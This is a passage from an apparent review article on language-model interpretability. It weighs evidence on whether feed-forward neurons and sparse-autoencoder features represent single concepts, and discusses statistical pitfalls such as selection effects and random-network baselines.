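
Errors in the tools can also make a neuron look less specific than it is. The Titanic neuron seemed to respond to unrelated things because the tool that judged its context looked only at the preceding text. In many of those cases, the neuron was detecting that "boat" would come next. For such reasons, Cammarata doesn't put much weight on the exact percentage, and says he included it because early readers of the essay felt lost without a rough number.

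Deciding whether two things are related is harder than choosing a cutoff. Most people would accept that the Titanic and steam engines are related, but a reader who expects a connection can find one between almost any two things. Cats and cars, for example, looked unrelated for years until someone proposed the V shape as the link. Students in Geva and colleagues' study found patterns even in the lists for random vectors.

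As a control, researchers could take many neurons with two meanings each and shuffle the meanings so that each new pair combines meanings from different neurons. Judges who don't know which pairs are real would then say which are related. If they called 80 per cent of the real pairs related and 10 per cent of the shuffled ones, that would be strong evidence against arbitrary mixing. If the figures were 80 and 70, the results would mostly reflect the judges' ability to find a link between any two meanings.

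### Do the weak activations matter?

Ignoring weak activations is reasonable only if the model doesn't rely on them. Tigges and colleagues, who work with Cammarata at Goodfire, tested this in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. In this kind of model, the neurons of a feed-forward layer are divided into groups called experts, and a router chooses a few experts for each token. The chosen experts in a layer have 4,096 neurons in total. For each token, the researchers kept the 320 strongest activations in each layer and set the other 3,776 (92.2 per cent) to zero.

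The model's loss rose by only 2.9 per cent, even though more than nine-tenths of the activations were removed. For a model with a loss of 2, that would be an increase to about 2.06, which lowers the typical probability of the correct token from 13.5 to 12.8 per cent. The 320 remaining neurons are different for each token, so the result doesn't mean that most neurons are useless.

An average can hide a large increase in loss on rare tokens. If the weak activations mattered for only one token in a hundred, and removing them raised the loss on those tokens by 5, the average would rise by 0.05. A rare but important ability could depend on such tokens. For ordinary text prediction, though, the experiment supports Cammarata's decision to focus on strong activations.

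Tigges and colleagues then examined what the strong activations do by tracing, for individual firings, which earlier neurons caused them and which later neurons they affected. They grouped firings with similar functions into "modes". Most neurons had either a single mode or one mode that accounted for nearly all of their effect. One neuron had a main mode for Colorado and a rare one for tornadoes.

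Looking at how the network uses a neuron is better than asking whether the texts seem related, because it relies less on a reader's imagination, but it still requires some judgement. A neuron used for both Colorado and tornadoes could have two functions, or one function that spread from one word to the other because "Colorado" and "tornado" end in the same letters or because Colorado has tornadoes. Tigges and colleagues say that a neuron's status can depend on what counts as a single concept, and that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

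Their research agents also wrote a description of each neuron they studied. Given a neuron's description, a second model could distinguish passages that make the neuron fire from random text with 95 per cent accuracy. This is easy for the Colorado neuron, because random text rarely has anything to do with Colorado. Passages about Utah or Kansas would better test whether the neuron responds to Colorado specifically or to American states in general.

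When a neuron rarely fires, a judge that is 95 per cent accurate can still be wrong about most of the passages it flags. If the neuron fires on one passage in a thousand, and the judge errs equally often on passages where it fires and passages where it doesn't, the neuron would fire on fewer than 2 per cent of the flagged passages.

Another test measured how much of a neuron's work its description captures. The researchers switched the neuron off, which increased the model's loss, and then supplied the activations that a simulator had predicted from the description. For strong activations, this undid 73 per cent of the increase that could be undone. If switching the neuron off raised the loss by 0.10 and at most 0.08 of that could be undone, the simulated activations would undo about 0.06. This test is much more demanding than telling Colorado from random text, because the simulator has to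 predict how strongly the neuron activates on each token.

The researchers also used the descriptions to write new text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. A vague description such as "place names" would probably not have been enough.

### What a neuron adds to the output

The evidence for polysemanticity mostly concerns the text that makes a neuron fire. Shone and Dunlap, in work for Anthropic's fellowship programme, looked instead at what a neuron contributes when it fires. Because a neuron's value vector never changes, the neuron can fire on unrelated texts and still make the same contribution to all of them.

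The "John" neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct looks polysemantic if we judge it by its inputs, because it responds to both a password-cracking program and the fourth Gospel, but its output adds only the concept "John". A neuron whose value vector combined "John" with, say, "rain" would be polysemantic in its output, because it would add both concepts every time it fired.

Shone and Dunlap looked for such mixtures with the J-lens and found that neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they sampled. This is a share of cases, not of neurons. A gated neuron could write one concept through its positive pole and an unrelated one through its negative pole without adding to this figure, since it can't use both poles on the same token.

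The J-lens may also miss part of what a neuron contributes. Gurnee and colleagues developed it to find concepts a model is ready to put into words. If a value vector carried information that only later layers use, such as a marker for the end of a clause, the list of tokens it promotes might not show this.

A neuron with one output and several unrelated triggers could be useful for controlling a model. Increasing the negative activation of the John neuron should promote "John" in any context. The same neuron would be a bad detector, because we couldn't tell from its firing whether the text is about the Bible or passwords.

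Much of the disagreement about polysemantic neurons comes from this difference between inputs and outputs. *Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity* lists five criteria that researchers use to decide whether a unit has a single meaning. They are whether it fires on a coherent set of inputs, whether it reliably detects a particular concept, whether a short description captures its behaviour, whether it has a single causal role, and whether it can be split into smaller parts. A unit can meet one criterion and fail another. The John neuron doesn't fire on a coherent set of inputs, unless one counts "places where John comes next" as a coherent set, but there is a good case that it has a single causal role.

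Shone and Dunlap's result on facts also counts against arbitrary mixing, since the many neurons behind a fact mostly represent concepts related to it. For Dublin, for example, one might expect neurons for Ireland, capitals and European cities. Superposition would instead suggest that many of the neurons seem unrelated to Dublin and that only their combination produces the answer.

This doesn't explain the athlete lookup that *Fact Finding* could not work out. It helps to know that the neurons behind an answer all write related concepts, but we would still need to know why the name "Michael Jordan" activates them and "Michael Smith" doesn't.

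### Larger models need more neurons per token

The result that a model can do without 92.2 per cent of its weakest expert activations comes from a single model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) tested 23 open models, with 270 million to 35 billion parameters, to see whether the result holds more widely. The study allowed each model the same 2.9 per cent rise in loss and measured how many neurons the model had to keep on each token to stay within it.

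Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons as the smallest, so it still needed about 20 times as many. The other three families of dense models (those without separate experts) showed the same pattern to a lesser extent.

| Family | Parameters | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
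|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

Part of the increase may come from how the study sets the limit, which is 2.9 per cent of each model's loss. A better model has a lower loss, so its limit is smaller in absolute terms. If a small model had a loss of 3.5 and a large one 2.5, the small model's loss could rise by 0.10 and the large model's by only 0.07. Using the same absolute limit for both models would probably give a somewhat smaller increase, but the difference in limits seems unlikely to explain a factor of 20.

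The study's results don't show whether a neuron stands for one concept, although its title suggests a rebuttal of Cammarata. A larger model could need more neurons because it makes finer distinctions. If one neuron for cars splits into several for different kinds of car, each neuron becomes more specific and the total number in use can rise. The increase is still a problem because it adds to the number of neurons a person would have to read about. Even if every neuron in the largest Gemma 3 model had a perfect description, reading the descriptions for the 286,000 neurons behind a single token would take more than three days at one per second.

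inneratom-ai also recounted the neurons in the model that Tigges and colleagues used. Their figure leaves out the shared expert, a group of neurons that is active on every token and that they left untouched. With the shared expert included, the model keeps about 18 per cent of its active neurons instead of 7.8 per cent. If one ranks all the active neurons together, 12 per cent are enough for the same loss. That is still a small share, and smaller than in the dense Gemma 3 models.

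Results from a mixture-of-experts model may make neurons in general look more concept-specific than they are. *The Expert Strikes Back* used sparse probing to compare expert neurons with those of dense models and found that the expert neurons were consistently less polysemantic. The gap grew as the router used a smaller share of the experts. However, Cammarata found the two kinds of model roughly similar, and the 90 per cent estimate comes from Qwen3-32B, a dense model. Both findings could be right, because sparse probing doesn't count how many jobs a pole has.

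Some of the difference may come from the router rather than the neurons. If a router sent only computer code to an expert, a neuron that fires on every bracket would look like a code neuron. In two mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai grouped the tokens with a standard clustering algorithm instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective. inneratom-ai didn't repeat this check on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token itself.

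The choice of text could matter as much as the choice of model. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) asks whether Goodfire's descriptions would still work on gibberish, on patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt, on system prompts and on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. This request for further tests is reasonable because a description that fits ordinary text could miss a neuron's role in the situations where people most want to understand a model, but it is not evidence that the descriptions fail.

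### Which claims really conflict

Some prominent researchers remain unconvinced. According to *Media Monitor*, Chris Potts of Stanford University considers Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, says that researchers understand less than 0.01 per cent of how the best models work. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind finds the work interesting but doesn't think it changes the overall picture much. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* (2026) adds that Nanda thinks the claim stretches the word "readable" too far.

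Potts's criticism was fairer in October than it is now, because Tigges and colleagues, and Shone and Dunlap, have since published experiments. Hilton's 0.01 per cent and Cammarata's 90 per cent are answers to different questions. One can know that a neuron writes "Trump" without knowing why the model activated it or how its output combined with that of thousands of others. Cammarata accepts that his findings are not a full solution and that we don't yet know how much combinations of neurons matter.

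A model can also have superposition and still have neurons that each stand for one concept. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like superposition in the residual stream but not among the neurons. The need for compression is much greater in the stream. In GPT-2 medium, 98,304 neurons write to a stream of only 1,024 numbers, so their value vectors can't all be perpendicular, even if each neuron stands for a single concept.

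Linsefors gives several reasons to expect less mixing among the neurons. Superposition everywhere would create too much noise, and correcting the errors probably wouldn't be worth the effort. VPD, a method that splits a model's weights into components, also finds fewer active components in the feed-forward layers than there are neurons. If the layers performed more functions than they have neurons, one would expect VPD to find more components than neurons. That inference depends on VPD finding all the components that matter.

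The claim that a neuron has one job is likewise compatible with the finding that politics involves thousands of neurons. A model could have one neuron for Trump, another for the word "senate" and another for election results, but none for politics as a whole. The claim is also consistent with Nordfors's observation that most neurons contribute to many topics, because a neuron that only detects percentages is useful for elections, football and weather forecasts.

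Cammarata's account does conflict with the older one over why different things share a neuron. Superposition predicts that the combinations will be mostly arbitrary, and that a network with fewer neurons will mix more unrelated things. Cammarata predicts that most combinations will make sense and that smaller networks will have broader neurons. One could test both predictions by training language models of several sizes on the same text and auditing their neurons, with shuffled pairs as a control.

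The answer matters for FreeCtrl's positions because they are in GPT-2 medium, a small model by today's standards. The value vector that promotes both "Japan" and "Singapore" looks like one of Cammarata's broad neurons, but one plausible example is little evidence about the others. The 1.7 per cent figure comes from GPT-2 XL, a larger version of the same design. The good results of 2026 come from much newer models, so they are only weak evidence that a position such as (14, 1078) has a single meaning.

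## Are learned features better units than neurons?

A single unit could detect "social security" in place of the three Pythia neurons that together detect it. Suppose each neuron's activation is either 0 or 1. A unit that adds the three activations, subtracts 2 and replaces negative results with 0 would output 1 when all three neurons are active and 0 otherwise. A sparse autoencoder learns thousands or millions of such units at once, without labels. Some of them isolate concepts very well, but which units it learns also depends on choices unrelated to the language model.

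### Training a sparse autoencoder

The autoencoder takes a vector $x$ from the model, such as the residual stream after one layer, and tries to reproduce it. An encoder computes an activation $f_i$ for each feature, and a decoder adds up the features' vectors in those amounts:

$$f_i = \mathrm{ReLU}(e_i \cdot x + b_i), \qquad \hat{x} = b + \sum_i f_i d_i$$

This is nearly the same formula as for a feed-forward layer, with $e_i$ as the key, $f_i$ as the coefficient and $d_i$ as the value vector. The difference lies in the training. A model's neurons help it predict the next token, while features only have to copy $x$ using as few of them as possible. The loss for one token is

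$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i \lVert d_i \rVert$$

The first term is the reconstruction error and the second is the sparsity penalty. A larger $\lambda$ leaves fewer features active. The penalty includes the length of $d_i$ because the autoencoder could otherwise reduce the penalty by making the activations tiny and the vectors very long. Some newer designs drop the penalty. TopK, for example, keeps only the $k$ largest activations and sets the rest to zero.

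Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, showed that the method works on a large commercial model, Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. They trained three autoencoders on its middle layer, with about 1, 4 and 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token. The features included ones for the Golden Gate Bridge, brain sciences and transit infrastructure. Many responded to the same concept in several languages and even in images, although the autoencoders were trained only on text.

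For each of four features, another model rated how well about 1,000 activations fitted the proposed meaning. The strong activations all fitted, but some of the bridge feature's weaker ones came from similar bridges and other monuments. Templeton and colleagues chose these features because they were easy to interpret, so we can't judge from the ratings how good a typical feature is.

The autoencoders also failed to reproduce up to 35 per cent of the variance in the activations. In the largest one, 65 per cent of the features were inactive on a sample of 10 million tokens, compared with 35 per cent in the middle-sized one. The largest therefore had eight times as many features as the middle-sized one but only about 4.3 times as many active features. Some of the inactive features may represent very rare things.

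Most researchers now work with autoencoders for open models. Two widely used sets are Gemma Scope, which offers about 16,000 or 65,000 features for Gemma-2-2B, and Llama Scope, which covers Llama-3.1-8B. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) trained four autoencoder designs on three models, including the newer Qwen3-8B.

### Looking for a football feature

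The quickest way to find a football feature is to search written descriptions of features. Neuronpedia, a website that hosts many public feature sets, has a page for each feature with the text that activates it most. A user can search for "football", open the candidates and check whether they activate on football in general or only on something narrower, such as club names.

The other way is to project every feature's vector $d_i$ onto the vocabulary and sort the features by their score for "football". This method has the same weaknesses as the keyword search for value vectors. It is best to use both methods and prefer features that both find.

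A learned feature is identified by a number, such as feature 6510 in the 16,000-feature Gemma Scope autoencoder for layer 3. Unlike a neuron's position, this number is meaningful only together with the autoencoder it comes from.

### Broad features split

A search for "sports" may find no sports feature, only features for individual sports such as football and tennis. This outcome can give a lower loss. Suppose football text puts (1, 0.5) in the stream and tennis text puts (1, −0.5), so the two sports share the first number. The table compares three possible lists of features, with $\lambda$ = 0.1.

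| Features in the list | Active on football text | Error | Penalty before λ | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sports (1, 0) | Sports at 1 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.35 |
| Sports (1, 0), football (0, 1), tennis (0, −1) | Sports at 1, football at 0.5 | 0 | 1.5 | 0.15 |
| Football (1, 0.5), tennis (1, −0.5) | Football at 1 | 0 | 1.12 | 0.11 |

If the list has room for only one feature, that feature has to cover both sports. If it has room for two, separate features for football and tennis give the lowest loss, lower than a list that also keeps a general sports feature. The model still represents what the sports have in common even though no feature stands for it, so a missing sports feature is not evidence that the model lacks the concept.

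Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, measured splitting with a simpler concept, the first letter of a word. In one Gemma Scope list, they found one feature for words starting with a lowercase "l" and another for words starting with a capital "L". They detected splits by checking how much better a classifier did with two features than with one. In the splits they inspected, the second feature raised the $F_1$ score by 0.05 to 0.1. They don't consider this kind of split a serious problem, since both features are easy to recognise. Splitting is more inconvenient for a topic like sports, where a user might have to find dozens of features.

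### General features miss obvious cases

Absorption is harder to notice. Feature 6510 looks like a feature for "starts with S" and has an $F_1$ score of 0.81, but it doesn't fire on "short". Feature 1085 fires instead. Its vector points only slightly in the "starts with S" direction (a cosine of 0.12, about a fifth of feature 6510's). But it is about five times as active on "short" as feature 6510 is on the words it detects, so it adds a similar amount of "starts with S" to the stream.

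Chanin and colleagues confirmed this by asking Gemma-2-2B for the word's first letter. Switching off feature 1085 affected the answer much more than switching off any other feature. After they removed the "starts with S" part of its vector, switching the feature off no longer had a significant effect.

They reproduced the problem in a toy model with four perpendicular concepts. A general concept was present 25 per cent of the time, and a narrower one was present 5 per cent of the time, always together with the general one. If each concept has its own feature of length 1, the average penalty for these two is 0.25 + 0.05 = 0.30. But the autoencoder can also put both concepts into the narrow feature's vector, which then has a length of $\sqrt{2}$, and leave the general feature off whenever the narrow one is on. The penalty falls to 0.20 + 0.05 × $\sqrt{2}$ ≈ 0.27, and the reconstruction is still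 perfect. The trained autoencoder did this, so its general feature missed a fifth of the cases it should have detected.

The same logic applies to topics, because text about football is always text about sports. A sports feature could fire on curling and fencing but not on football, because football is common enough to have its own feature. Someone who read only the examples that activate the sports feature most strongly would not notice that football was missing.

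Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every autoencoder they tested, including hundreds of public ones. It was more common in autoencoders with more features and in those with fewer features active at once. They measured it only for first letters, so the rate for topics could be higher or lower. They also used a strict measure, counting a case only if the main features were completely inactive and one other feature clearly dominated.

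### Different random starts give different features

If an autoencoder's features were simply the language model's own concepts, the random numbers its training starts from should hardly matter. Paulo and Belrose (2025) tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* by comparing pairs of autoencoders trained on the same data in the same order, with only the random starting numbers changed.

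To compare two lists, they paired each feature in one with a feature in the other to maximize the average cosine similarity, once using the encoder vectors and once using the decoder vectors. A feature counted as shared if it had the same partner in both pairings and both similarities were at least 0.7. Unrelated vectors with hundreds of dimensions would practically never be that similar by chance.

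By this standard, two autoencoders for a layer of Pythia 160M, with about 32,000 features each, shared 42 per cent of their features. Two for Llama 3 8B, with about 131,000 each, shared only 30 per cent. Larger autoencoders generally shared a smaller proportion of their features, so increasing their size doesn't seem to bring us closer to a definitive list.

Some of the unshared features were meaningful. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.865 out of 1 for how well it predicted when the feature was active. The feature paired with it in the other list had a similarity of about 0.10 and responded to word fragments.

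Paulo and Belrose then compared nine autoencoders for Pythia. About 35 per cent of an autoencoder's features appeared in none of the other eight. If every feature had the same 42 per cent chance of appearing in each of the others, only about 1 per cent ($0.58^8$) would be missing from all eight. Some features must therefore reappear almost every time and others almost never.

### Replies and more consistent training

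Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, examined these two groups more closely by training 96 TopK autoencoders, with about 16,000 features each, on one layer of GPT-2. On average, a feature had a close match in about 75 per cent of the other lists. About 52 per cent of features were stable (reappearing at least 95 per cent of the time) and about 10 per cent were unstable (reappearing at most 5 per cent of the time). These numbers look much better than 42 per cent, partly because the lists were shorter and a match required only similar decoder vectors.

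The unstable features also matter less on average. Gerasimov and colleagues switched off four times as many unstable features as stable ones, to make up for the unstable ones firing less often and more weakly, and the reconstruction still worsened much less. Unstable features tend to respond to spelling or punctuation. The word "substring" appears in 39 per cent of their descriptions, compared with 11 per cent for stable features. This suggests that features for topics such as politics or football are more likely to be stable. But an unstable feature could still be important for a rare topic, even if the average impact is low.

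They argue that many unstable features are different descriptions of the same part of the activation space. Suppose some activations are spread evenly around a circle. Three vectors at 0, 120 and 240 degrees describe them exactly as well as three at 60, 180 and 300 degrees. But the closest vectors in the two sets are 60 degrees apart, a cosine of 0.5, so none would count as a match. In GPT-2, the unstable features from different runs largely occupied the same subspace.

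This means the autoencoder hasn't missed that part of the model's activity, but also that we shouldn't treat its individual vectors there as the model's concepts. In a related theorem, Ghosh and colleagues prove that, with enough data, autoencoders trained on different amounts of it will learn the same features, but only if, among other conditions, there is a single best list of features to find. The circle doesn't meet this condition because it has infinitely many best lists.

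Training autoencoders on more data makes their features more consistent between runs, but some remain unstable. Ghosh and colleagues compared autoencoders for Gemma-2-2B trained on smaller amounts of data with one trained on 500 million tokens. After 5 million tokens, only 2 per cent of the features closely matched one in the larger run, compared with 29 per cent after 50 million. Yet after 5 million tokens, the reconstruction was already close to that of the larger run, and the best single feature for a given concept detected it about equally well. Two runs could therefore both produce a usable sports feature, but not the same one. In the GPT-2 experiments, about 8 per cent of features were still unstable after 10 billion tokens.

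The stability of features also depends on the autoencoder's design. An autoencoder with the older ReLU and penalty design had 81 per cent stable features and only 0.3 per cent unstable ones. However, it left 16.7 per cent of the variance unexplained, compared with 10.8 per cent for TopK with a similar number of active features. JumpReLU, which learns an activation threshold for each feature, may be a better compromise. With 58 active features, it left 11.6 per cent of the variance unexplained, and only 3.4 per cent of its features were unstable.

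Gerasimov and colleagues also built a more consistent list by pooling features from several runs, removing near-duplicates and keeping those that reappeared most often. After brief further training, the new list reconstructed the activations about as well as an ordinary one. This method requires several training runs. Other groups have tried tying features to examples in the data, ordering them so that the first ones matter most, or training on text generated by the model. These methods make the list more reproducible, but it can still have split or absorbed features because every run optimises the same kind of loss.

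### Circuits made of neurons

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tests the common assumption that it takes far more neurons than learned features to explain the same behaviour. It does this by looking for circuits, which are small sets of units that are enough for a particular task.

Their main task was subject-verb agreement. For example, "The secretaries near the cars" should continue with "have" rather than "has". They used four kinds of sentence, with 300 pairs of examples of each kind to choose the units and 40 to test them. Let $m$ be the score Llama-3.1-8B gives the correct verb form minus the score it gives the wrong one. They measured

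$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}, \qquad \text{completeness} = \frac{m(\overline{C}) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

where $M$ is the intact model. $C$ is the model with everything outside the circuit fixed at its average activation, $\overline{C}$ is the model with only the circuit fixed, and $\varnothing$ is the model with everything fixed. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0. If the intact model prefers the correct verb by 4 points, the circuit alone by 3.6, the rest alone by 0.4 and the fully fixed model by 0, the faithfulness is 0.9 and the completeness 0.1.

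About 200 neurons, or about 0.04 per cent of the model's total, were enough for nearly perfect values of both. This is roughly the same as the number of learned features needed. The number of distinct neurons may be smaller, because a neuron that matters at two token positions counts twice.

Two changes made neurons look better than in earlier comparisons. First, Arora and colleagues used the neurons' own activations. Earlier work had often used the feed-forward layer's outputs instead, which required circuits about 100 times as large. Second, they replaced integrated gradients with RelP, which needs one backward pass and treats each nonlinear step as multiplication by a fixed number. With integrated gradients, learned features still had a small advantage.

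They also traced circuits for state capitals, addition, antonyms and the gender a model infers for its user, using the chat version of the same model. Some of the neurons they list are:

| Task | Concept | Position and pole |
|---|---|---|
| State capitals | Texas | (6, 10965) negative, (21, 3093) positive |
| State capitals | Naming a capital | (23, 8079) negative |
| Addition | Sum ends in 1 | (21, 10677) negative |
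| Antonyms | Hot | (16, 1694) positive |
| Antonyms | Temperature | (14, 13885) negative |
| Antonyms | Size | (14, 2801) negative |
| User's gender | Male | (24, 4684) positive |
| User's gender | Non-binary | (18, 7765) positive |

The "hot" neuron is a good example of a concept neuron that doesn't just detect a word. The antonym task had 54 prompts, one for each of six words in nine languages, and the neuron's contribution to the answer perfectly separated the nine prompts about "hot" from the rest. A given neuron would do this by chance about once in 5 billion tries, so chance can't plausibly explain the result, even with 458,752 neurons.

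But a small circuit isn't necessarily easy to understand. For the question about the capital of the state containing Dallas, the method found 257 neurons, and Arora and colleagues picked out 23 with particularly meaningful descriptions. The automated description of the neuron for sums ending in 1 mentions the word "and" before lists, so someone searching the descriptions for arithmetic wouldn't find it. None of the tasks concerns a broad topic such as politics. The results show that circuits of neurons can be as small as circuits built from the sets of learned features they tested, but not that each neuron has one meaning.

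### Which to use for a topic

The main advantages of neurons for locating a topic are practical. They require no training, and neuron (23, 8079) in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is the same for everyone who uses that model. Together, the neurons also account for everything a feed-forward layer computes from its input, whereas an autoencoder always leaves some of the activations unexplained. But a topic may involve thousands of neurons, many of which also help with other topics.

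Learned features are more useful when no single neuron represents the concept, as with "social security". A user who wants to detect sports should collect the features for individual sports as well as any general one, and test them together on labelled text to find the cases they miss. It also helps to check whether the same features appear in an autoencoder trained with a different random seed. Gemma Scope may not be suitable for this check, because Paulo and Belrose learned from its developers that all its autoencoders used the same seed.

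With enough labelled text, a direction learned by a linear classifier may work better than either a feature or a neuron. In Chanin and colleagues' first-letter task, no Gemma Scope feature matched a linear classifier trained on the residual stream, and Feldhus and Kopf cite a 2025 study in which autoencoders also did worse than such classifiers. Feature lists remain useful for discovering distinctions that nobody thought to label, because a classifier finds only the concept its labels describe.

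## How can a located unit turn out not to be real?

A search for a concept unit nearly always returns a candidate, because a model has so many units that some will appear to match the concept for unrelated reasons. A unit can score well by luck, or seem to represent the concept only because of the texts searched or the rule used to rank units. It can also carry information about the concept that the model doesn't use.

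Much of the recent evidence comes from *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (Wu, Zhao and Chen, 2026). They audited 17 open models, with 0.6 to 72 billion parameters, for internal structures like those found in neuroscience, such as neurons for single concepts or numbers.

### The best of 100,000 neurons

A common measure of how well a neuron separates two kinds of text is d′ ("d prime"):

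$$d' = \frac{\mu_{\text{concept}} - \mu_{\text{other}}}{\sqrt{\left(\sigma_{\text{concept}}^2 + \sigma_{\text{other}}^2\right)/2}}$$

Here $\mu$ is the neuron's average activation on each kind of text and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation. A neuron that averages 5 on sports sentences and 3 on others, with a standard deviation of 1 on both, has a d′ of 2. If the activations follow bell curves and the cutoff lies halfway between the averages, a neuron with a d′ of 2 misclassifies about one sentence in six. With a d′ of 6, it misclassifies about one in 740.

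On a small sample, the luckiest of many unrelated neurons can score very high. With $n$ sentences of each kind, the quantity $d'\sqrt{n/2}$ for an unrelated neuron follows Student's t distribution with $2n-2$ degrees of freedom. This gives the typical best score among 98,304 random neurons, the number in GPT-2 medium:

| Sentences of each kind | Best d′ by luck |
|---|---|
| 5 | 5.9 |
| 10 | 2.6 |
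| 50 | 0.9 |
| 500 | 0.3 |

Real activations are correlated and don't follow bell curves, so these numbers are only approximate. Still, a d′ of 6 is very weak evidence that a unit is real if it comes from searching a whole model with five sentences of each kind.

Wu and colleagues measured the effect of selection directly. In a representative model, the neurons that best separated single concepts had a d′ of about 6 on the data used to choose them, but only about 2 on new data. This is a fall of two-thirds, though Wu and colleagues call it roughly a halving. A neuron ranks highly partly because it responds to the concept and partly because, by chance, it separates those particular sentences well, and the chance part doesn't carry over to new sentences.

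They also compared the results with a pseudo-concept null, the score that the same procedure produces for a made-up concept. Several real concepts scored below this null on new data, so there was no evidence that the neurons located for them represented anything. A d′ of 2 is still useful, and some of the other neurons probably do respond to their concepts.

Small test sets have caused the same problem in image recognition. An earlier study reported that 9.6 per cent of the neurons in an object-recognition network were selective for the number of objects in a picture. *On Numerosity of Deep Neural Networks* (2020) repeated the analysis with between 5 and 100 pictures per condition. The share of number-selective neurons fell steeply to zero as the number of pictures grew. With few enough pictures, the analysis found number-selective neurons even in an untrained network.

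One remedy is a stricter significance threshold. *In Search of Grandmother Cells* (2026), which looks for single-concept neurons in models of tabular data, multiplies each neuron's p-value by the number of neurons, by the number of concepts, and by 2 because it uses the better of two tests. With the same correction, a result for FreeCtrl's 98,304 value vectors and 13 listed attributes would need an uncorrected p-value below 1 in 51 million to be significant at the usual 5 per cent level.

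Another remedy is to shuffle the labels, repeat the whole search, and record the best score each time. Robbani (2026) did this in *Readable, Faithful, Used* for the 1,024 attention heads of Mistral-7B, to test whether any head represents groups of Americans as similar when they give similar survey answers. Robbani divided people in six ways, such as by age and party, and scored each head by a correlation.

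In the top 5 per cent of searches with shuffled labels, the best head reached a correlation of 0.34 to 0.46. The best heads found with the real labels all did better than chance, though some only narrowly. For race and religion, the best head's correlation fell from 0.45 to between 0.21 and 0.32 when Robbani chose the head on one part of the data and scored it on another. For age and party, it fell from 0.74 to about 0.6.

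### Networks with nothing to find

Correcting for the number of neurons doesn't help if the method would succeed on a network that has learned nothing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from an experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it pictures of people, and found apparent responses to their emotions. The paper runs a similar test on a BERT model whose weights are all random. On 300 sentences from film reviews, some of the model's activations correlated with sentiment at the usual significance level, and a probe predicted sentiment better than chance.

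A correction for multiple comparisons would remove the correlations but not the probe's success, because even a random network turns "wonderful" and "terrible" into different vectors, which a probe can learn to tell apart. The probe detects information that was already in the words, so its accuracy doesn't show that the network has learned anything about sentiment. The paper also cites work in which sparse autoencoders found apparently interpretable features in randomly initialised transformers.

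The natural comparison for a trained model is the same architecture with random weights. Twenty randomised versions are enough for a basic test, because if training made no difference, the trained model would have only a 1 in 21 chance (4.8 per cent) of scoring higher than all of them. Researchers can also randomise only part of the network, or randomly rotate its activations to test whether individual neurons differ from random combinations of neurons.

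### One neuron, several meanings

Even a real pattern may depend on the text collection. In the classic example, *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) studied the 768 numbers in BERT's final output for a sentence. They call these numbers neurons, though they are not feed-forward neurons. On questions from the website Quora, neuron 221 was highest for questions about the meaning of songs. On one set of Wikipedia sentences, it was highest for historical events with a date, and on sentences from novels, it was highest for people taking things out of pockets and briefcases.

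Bolukbasi and colleagues looked at the top ten sentences for 25 neurons and found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron across four text collections. Random directions looked just as meaningful as the neurons. Two annotators both saw a pattern in 82 per cent of the lists for random directions, 80 per cent of the lists for neurons, and 14 per cent of randomly drawn sets of sentences.

Their explanation is that BERT places similar sentences close together, so the sentences furthest along any direction are likely to be neighbours with something in common. Each text collection also occupies its own region of the space, so the sentences furthest along the same direction form a different group in each collection. Song questions may be the Quora sentences that happen to lie furthest in direction 221.

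Some of the directions do have a consistent meaning. For about 1.6 per cent of the pairs of a neuron and a common word, the word became steadily more or less frequent as activation rose in all four collections. This is far more pairs than chance would produce.

*Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) argues that neurons which predict one particular next token are less vulnerable to the illusion, because they should promote that token whatever the context. It also uses the Pile, a mixture of many text sources, and each neuron's strongest examples came from at least two of those sources. The paper acknowledges that the illusion could still occur if a neuron's strongest activations came from only one kind of text.

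The same argument applies in part to FreeCtrl, whose claim that the value vector at (14, 1078) promotes "sports" doesn't depend on a text collection. A claim about which text activates the neuron would depend on the collection used. Pythia's baseball neuron, for example, looked more like a topic neuron on news text than on Wikipedia.

### When the ranking rule decides the answer

The way a search ranks neurons can also predetermine its conclusion. Wu and colleagues looked for neurons that respond to numbers, using the prompt "The number is" followed by a number from 1 to 40. They wanted to know whether these neurons respond more strongly as the number grows (monotonic) or most strongly to numbers of a particular size (bell-shaped).

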